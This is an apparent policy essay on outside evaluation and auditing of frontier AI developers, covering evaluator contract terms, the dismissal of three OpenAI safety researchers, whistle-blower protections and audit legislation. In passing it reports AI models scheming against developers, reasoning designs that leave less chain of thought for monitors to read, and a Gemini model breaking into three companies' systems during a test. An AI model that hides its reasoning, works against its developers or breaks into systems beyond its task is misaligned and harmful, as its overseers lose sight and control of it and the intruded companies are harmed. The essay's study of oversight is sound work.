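Both proposals have drawbacks. An employee is less likely to speak freely to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. If the ban applied to whole organisations instead of individual staff, each evaluator would depend on one company for access, and nobody could compare two companies from the inside.

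The harder problem is that the same information can be both a company secret and evidence needed to judge the danger. For example, how fast a company's AI is improving, and why, matters to its competitors as well as to anyone assessing the risk. Reuters saw a contract that let a company block confidential information from an evaluator's report. The effect of such a clause depends on who decides what counts as confidential.

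Anthropic told Reuters that the report of its demands did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

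Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, point out that an evaluator may need to keep its test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise prepare a model for them. They want arrangements that protect both sides' secrets.

Publishing a conclusion without its evidence protects a company's secrets, but it gives readers only the evaluator's word instead of what Tirole's successors call hard evidence. The more a company redacts, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's honesty and skill.

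### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October, and Reuters reported the main points. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact their reports, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee.

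Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices. But they work in a setting similar to that of the New York bank examiners who came to defer to the banks they worked in, and no contract can rule out such deference.

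SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it may later give SecureBio more access and rights. An evaluator hoping for a higher tier has a reason to please the company.

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for Faculty's work but has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture has also run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation fee if Faculty's report is unfavourable, just as company auditors once risked losing consulting contracts with the companies they audited.

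### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length.

Apollo has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A second, broader METR assessment depends on further agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own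 alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The table sorts the terms by the six controls over a monitor. "Undisclosed" means that published accounts of the arrangements don't give the term.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chooses the evaluators | OpenAI chooses the assessors and in many cases approves each team member |
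| Payment | METR takes no fee; Anthropic pays Faculty; SecureBio undisclosed | METR takes no fee; the others undisclosed |
| Dismissal | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, though the known terms are short |
| Access | METR: close to an employee's. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report. Faculty: less than METR's, details undisclosed | METR: one training run. Apollo and Transluce: selected models, data and staff. Goodfire: "deep access", details undisclosed |
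| Publication | METR: no veto, and it can dispute redactions publicly. SecureBio: needs approval. Faculty: undisclosed | Apollo: two reports, with redactions. Transluce: nothing on internal-only models. Goodfire: will publish what it learns. METR: undisclosed |
| Later employment | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The companies' announcements mostly covered access and publication, the subjects of the October dispute. The gaps in the table matter as much as the terms, because a right to publish may be worth little if the company can end the evaluation at will.

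Critics compared OpenAI's terms with chief executive Sam Altman's promise that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the evaluations over time. The newsletter thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

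The rule on conversations may do the most damage. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Complaining to Apollo would therefore identify the employee to OpenAI, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, and OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over sharing information with outsiders. An employee with something serious to report would be safer going to a regulator or a newspaper.

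Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms protect Apollo, but a company that objects to a finding can usually identify confidential information in the supporting evidence and request a redaction on that ground.

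### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms so that a company can't pick the evaluator that asks for the least. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers had signed it by October.

The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Each company should have several evaluators, who may publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and to publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process, which may protect only critical interests such as security and intellectual property. They should be safe from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding should continue after an unflattering report. They should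 also have the access of a highly privileged employee, including private conversations with staff.

METR's terms at Anthropic nearly meet the letter's condition on access. Faculty's position conflicts with the condition on other business, and SecureBio's need for approval conflicts with the one on editorial control. The limits on conversations and scope at OpenAI fall well short of the letter's conditions. The letter is not binding, and its signatories include people whose organisations would do the evaluating, so they have an interest in gaining access as well as in being independent.

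The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, has a checklist covering time, access, ownership and conflicts of interest that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results. The public learned from this checklist that SecureBio had four business days to test Astra, while AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The checklist lets readers see poor terms and discount the results, even when an evaluator is too weak to refuse those terms.

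### Donors, job offers and the next invitation

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard lets evaluators look more independent than they are. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how wealthy investors in AI companies also give to charities, those charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that judged oil companies.

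METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so donations can fund an evaluator on a large scale without company fees. They also shift some of the power over payment to donors. How donors' interests would affect reports is unclear, because someone who owns shares in Anthropic gains from reassuring ones, while many donors in this field give because they fear AI and may prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure, not anyone's intentions. His test, borrowed from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts.

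Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the wording of AEF-1. The checklist has a question about whether evaluation staff are also working for the company or a direct competitor, but none about past or future jobs. He notes that METR answered "no" for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was discussing a job there. The answer was correct because the question was too narrow to cover job discussions. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

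He also points out that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose shares a competitor holds in them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. The public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any influence.

The checklist has gaps, but AEF-1 also has a general clause that requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. An evaluator who reads the clause honestly would report a job offer. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which counts in METR's favour, but the next evaluator may answer only the specific questions. Adding a question about past jobs and pending offers would take almost no effort. Disclosure would still leave the person with the job offer on the team, while a stricter rule would remove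 them.

Bak-Coleman also objects that evaluators want to be invited back, which is the structural capture Meredith Whittaker described. No wording can remove that pressure, which will remain unless someone other than the company decides whom to invite.

Replies have been thin. After the first essay, people involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, which led him to write the second.

### What evaluators have published

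OpenAI's four assessors had barely started by early December 2026. The closest thing to a full embedded assessment with published findings is METR's 5 November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. But METR had access to internal data and staff interviews for about 11 weeks.

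METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI use. It gave little weight to employees' own estimates, which ran as high as 12 times, because they came from informal polls and because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also found that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

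Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. McCandlish's statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR. The safety argument is serious, but outsiders can't assess it without the details, and the company that made the decision also profits from secrecy.

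The report contradicted something Anthropic had published, which is some evidence of independence. That evidence is weakened by Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public, since investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast. An earlier review is more persuasive. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it. Anthropic gained nothing obvious from that review, and it gave METR more access a few months later.

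Critical findings like this are more informative about an evaluator's independence than approvals are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an independent evaluator would reject 30% of a company's safety claims and a captured one would reject 5%. One rejection then multiplies the odds that the evaluator is independent by six. One approval lowers those odds by only about 26%, because both kinds of evaluator approve most claims, so about six approvals cancel one rejection. The calculation assumes that the company can't stage a rejection, but it might tolerate criticism of something minor to make later approvals more credible.

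A contract can reveal problems before there are any findings. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review of Anthropic's chapter on biological weapons. The review may well be fair, and the contract doesn't show that Anthropic would withhold approval, but if the review is favourable, readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. METR can publish without approval, but its staff could still miss a problem, or stop regarding it as one after months in Anthropic's offices.

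The Gujarat researchers could measure such failures because a second team repeated the auditors' work. Most embedded evaluators have separate tasks, so nobody repeats their work. But at OpenAI, METR and Apollo will both look for signs that models learned to misbehave in training. If OpenAI let them examine some of the same records and write down their conclusions before discussing them, each could back-check the other.

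## Case reports of employees and journalists exposing problems at AI companies

Outside evaluators need employees who will tell them where to look. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The researchers believe OpenAI fired them for their contact with outside evaluators or for pressing the company on safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and broke its trust.

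### The leak inquiry

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this "chain of thought" and may notice when a model plans something it shouldn't. The three researchers had worked together on a 2025 paper urging companies to preserve the chain of thought. By the summer of 2026, some people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down.

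Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted it in an internal OpenAI channel and by August had helped write a similar one. He says he discussed his version with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets. Korbak was in contact with Greenblatt about the Hugging Face inquiry, partly through the messaging app Signal.

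On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the story within weeks. Its security staff questioned several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically.

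A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October. The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026). The table draws on the letter and the researchers' posts and interviews.

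| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the inquiry |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people supported the work, he checked in with his managers, and he removed sensitive details |
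| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove it. She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that there had been a further breach of trust not mentioned in the letter. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not publicly described the further breach.

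### What the evidence can settle

Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired the three researchers or that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the app and that it also had other reasons for firing them. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were clear. Each could be partly right, because a company can have a clear rule about which apps to use without having decided what its staff may tell an outside investigator.

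The researchers' record of speaking out is weaker evidence of retaliation than it may seem. People who campaign for safety tend to have contacts in outside safety groups, so a leak inquiry in which Greenblatt was a suspect would have led to them even if OpenAI had no wish to retaliate. OpenAI had also tolerated blunt public criticism. While employed there, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so, as thezvi recounts.

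The use of disappearing messages is also weak evidence of leaking. Korbak calls it basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and if honest employees use disappearing messages as often as leakers do, finding them on a phone doesn't help an investigator tell the two groups apart. But the automatic deletion may also have removed messages that could have cleared the researchers.

Wang's case is the hardest to fit into either account. The reason she says she was given has nothing to do with Greenblatt, and OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with her access to the executive's inbox. A thorough investigation might have turned up unrelated violations by three people, but a company that wanted to get rid of three critics might also have found a different reason for each.

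OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This explains why it gave the public no details, but not why it gave Korbak none in writing, as he says. It may have feared a lawsuit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, says the company told him exactly why, and thezvi observes that giving these reasons made OpenAI look worse. A company that had learned from this might keep quiet whether its reasons were good or bad, so OpenAI's silence doesn't favour either account.

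### What has emerged since

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked him to tell them by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked him to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information.

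Their letter cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from the group's leader, Greg Casar, didn't mention these warnings.

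On the day of the second letter, OpenAI said that its new monitoring system, when run on the old records, flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the two employees' complaint, although an attack is easier to detect with a system built afterward, because its designers know what to look for.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal records that may show what other staff had warned about.

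The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR. It didn't, though METR's November terms were narrower than METR had proposed. In a post quoted by thezvi, Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He said he had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised evaluators employee-level access, and nobody had a good answer.

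### Why other staff may go quiet

An OpenAI employee who is considering whether to talk to an evaluator could be frightened by what happened to the researchers even if she doubts their account. Suppose she thinks there is only a 20% chance that they lost their jobs for talking to outsiders. She puts her own risk of dismissal for doing the same at 10% if they did and 1% if they didn't. Her overall estimate is then 2.8%, nearly three times the 1% it would be if she fully believed OpenAI.

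Even an employee who believes OpenAI's account doesn't know what the three who were dismissed did wrong. If OpenAI had named a forbidden act, she could avoid it and keep talking to evaluators. Since it hasn't, her safest course is to avoid outsiders altogether. An unexplained dismissal can therefore deter employees from much more than the misconduct behind it.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, but frightened employees are unlikely to give interviews about it. One of the few ways to detect a change would be to count how many staff still speak in public. Korbak and colleagues note that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to slow down AI development. A much shorter list next time would be a bad sign, though it wouldn't reveal what the people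 missing from it knew.

The letter asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its November terms make one rule clearer to staff, which is that Apollo must tell OpenAI if someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo. OpenAI also says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on its approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio.

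### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI already had a reputation for silencing staff. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of what they owned.

When former employees said nothing bad about OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether they were content or bound by an agreement like this. The arrangement became public because not everyone signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company later, as Transformer reported in *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Vox then obtained the documents.

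Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such a clause. Within days, OpenAI dropped the ban on criticism from its exit papers, released most former employees from it and promised not to cancel vested equity. The terms had been in place for years before a week of press coverage led OpenAI to drop them.

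In July 2024, anonymous whistle-blowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). They alleged that the agreements required employees to seek the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to a reward. Five senators also asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the agreements.

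Aschenbrenner's dismissal dates from the same period and resembles the later ones. OpenAI's main official reason was that he had leaked information in a brainstorming document, which he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He says OpenAI also told him that it would have given him only a warning if he had not sent the board a memo about weak security (*OpenAI #8* quotes his account). OpenAI later denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

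### Incidents that companies did not announce

In September 2026, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a contractor's test in May 2026.

Google may have warned the companies or the authorities privately, so that delay doesn't show that it hid the intrusions from them. But everyone involved had a reason to avoid publicity. Google had its reputation to protect, the contractor would want to keep its client, and a company that admits to a break-in may lose customers. Hugging Face, by contrast, published its own account of the July attack, which outsiders could compare with OpenAI's records. When the victims also stay silent, the public depends on a reporter finding someone willing to disclose what happened.

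In a 2024 letter to Altman, the US legislators Warren and Trahan describe how Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Unlike most insiders' claims, his account was confirmed by the company it embarrassed, which makes it unusually strong evidence.

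### Which reports the law protects

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has given some AI company employees whistle-blower protections since January 2026. General whistle-blower laws provide other protections, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill on AI whistle-blowers in May 2025.

| Law or bill | Who it covers | What they may report | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and certain colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem |
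| New York, general whistle-blower law | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| US Congress, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and superiors |
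| European Union, whistle-blower directive, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers in a broad sense, including former staff and contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels and public authorities, and the public under certain conditions |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel. But the act covers a narrow group, so an engineer with no safety duties who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistle-blower law, which covers breaches of law but not dangers that are legal. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not meet that definition, though if a company broke the act by covering up such an incident, an employee could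 still report that.

None of these laws lists outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports. The EU directive lets a company hire a third party to run its internal reporting channel, so an evaluator could receive such reports if the company appointed it. EU law also protects people who go public, including to the press, in circumstances such as imminent danger or the authorities' failure to act in time. The US protections in the table don't cover disclosures to journalists.

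In June 2024, current and former staff of AI companies published an open letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They argued that ordinary whistle-blower protection is not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An evaluator such as METR could have been that organisation.

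SB 53 therefore probably doesn't protect the three researchers' conversations with METR and Greenblatt. It might protect their warnings to superiors about less readable models, if they had reasonable cause to think the danger was specific and substantial. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. OpenAI would have to give its reasons in court, unless the parties settled first.

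A federal law could weaken these protections without mentioning employees. Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. If SB 53 could no longer impose those duties, it would stop protecting employees who report violations of them.

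### Secrets worth keeping

AI companies do have secrets that others want to steal. Shortly before the dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, The Free Press Journal reported. Anthropic gives METR much wider access than OpenAI does, but still tells its employees not to discuss the design of its models with METR because it considers such details especially likely to leak.

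A model's design determines how much of its reasoning people can read. An employee who thinks a new design is dangerous can hardly explain why without describing it, so a rule that keeps the design secret from competitors also stops her from warning evaluators. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats whistle-blowing as a remedy for this kind of secrecy. Since 2016, US trade secret law has provided a limited version of this remedy by protecting people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of law.

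That exception shows that an employee can share a secret outside the company without exposing it to competitors. It doesn't help an employee whose company is doing something dangerous but legal, and it doesn't cover disclosures to METR. Her company could let her describe the design to a few named evaluators who have agreed to keep it confidential. If it won't, she can take the design to the attorney general under SB 53, provided her job is covered and the danger is specific enough, but that office may not have anyone who understands it.

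## Laws and proposals on who may audit frontier AI developers

Illinois was the first US state to require frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and the first audits aren't due until 2028. Until then, outside audits of these companies in the United States depend mostly on voluntary promises, though a stronger bill is pending in Congress. The European Union has required yearly audits of large online platforms since 2023. In almost all of these arrangements, the company chooses and pays its auditor.

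### State laws

The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it each year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports. The law also bars financial ties between auditor and developer, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

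The audit checks whether the developer meets the act's requirements for a "frontier AI framework" (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The developer writes this framework itself, setting out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only its own staff use. A developer that promises little will find it easier to pass than one that promises a lot, and it can keep those promises and still release a dangerous model. The act discourages developers from weakening their frameworks later by requiring them to publish and justify any material change within 30 days (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

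Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and Wilson Sonsini notes that it rules out private lawsuits. If an audit found violations and the attorney general did nothing, the developer would face little more than bad publicity.

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires audits, although advocates pushed for an audit requirement in both states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

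Two other California bills, both from 2025, concern the auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm people caused with its models. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. It would not require any company to have an audit.

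The legal defence in SB 813 would give developers a reason to want a certificate, even one that revealed nothing about safety, much as US insurers want high ratings for risky bonds. A certifier could then attract clients by being easy to satisfy, unless the attorney general noticed and withdrew its designation. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed California legislation to accredit independent verifiers, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026).

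### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" is then to assess the same controls. The internal team and the outside assessor both report to an independent committee of the board, which is to make sure the company fixes any problems.

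The accord's arrangement closely resembles the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added, and it could help a board that doubts what its executives say. It helps the public less, because the accord doesn't require anyone to publish a report. The accord also doesn't define independence. A company could keep its promise by hiring an evaluator for a narrow task and withholding the results.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump called the approach "self-policing". The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

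### Europe's code and its platform audits

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate any model that could pose risks on a very large scale. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The company picks the evaluators and passes their reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

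Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, but only when the company's information is inadequate or a serious risk needs investigating. Developers will therefore still hire most evaluators.

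The EU has more experience with audits of online platforms. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the year before or after the audit, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about each recommendation. The platform must later publish the audit report without the confidential parts.

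The first reports came out in late 2024, and the largest accounting firms wrote most of them. Several platforms received negative overall opinions, so company-paid auditors do sometimes report failures. But a single failed duty is enough for a negative opinion, and the immediate consequence is only a written plan. An auditor risks more by reporting a failure that could stop a product launch. Nobody repeated the auditors' work as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so the reports can't show how many failures the auditors missed or left out.

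Platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections, but no law sets a numerical threshold for how much is enough, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Under the European Commission's audit rules, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject them but has no official alternative.

The European Commission began investigating X almost a year before the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act appeared. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, while the law was still a proposal, that auditors might come to depend on a few very large platforms. Frontier AI auditors could face the same problem, since they would have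 even fewer clients.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. One would be a yearly check of whether a developer follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. It would apply to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over the past three years. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

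The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the framework itself is good enough and report at least every six months. Its work would cover models that only the company's staff use.

The developer would choose and pay the IVO, but the IVO would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would write the rules on its funding and conflicts of interest. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't keep a finished report from the government. The report would have to describe any material limits on the IVO's access. Federal or state officials who thought the public version hid too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.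 METR, by contrast, can only object publicly to what Anthropic removes.

The Under Secretary could also order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which would work like a back-check. The bill doesn't set how often this should happen or require a different IVO to do it. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give an IVO a good reason to report problems, though a cautious one might list every minor fault to protect itself. Losing the licence would be an IVO's main risk, because the bill shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

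The standard IVOs would apply is hard to measure. Protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $5 billion and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the model passes, but if the chance is one in 100, the expected harm is $10 billion and it fails. Honest experts could disagree by that much, and an IVO that wanted to please its client could choose the lower estimate.

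The bill also leaves later regulations to settle when a developer must make the changes an IVO recommends. After an ordinary bad finding, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it had responded or intended to respond, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was adequate. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or misleading the government. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

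The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. OpenAI later said it could support the independent verification requirement, but it didn't endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the prospect of a competitive market in verifiers. Competition could improve verifiers' methods, but it could also reward leniency as long as developers choose the verifier.

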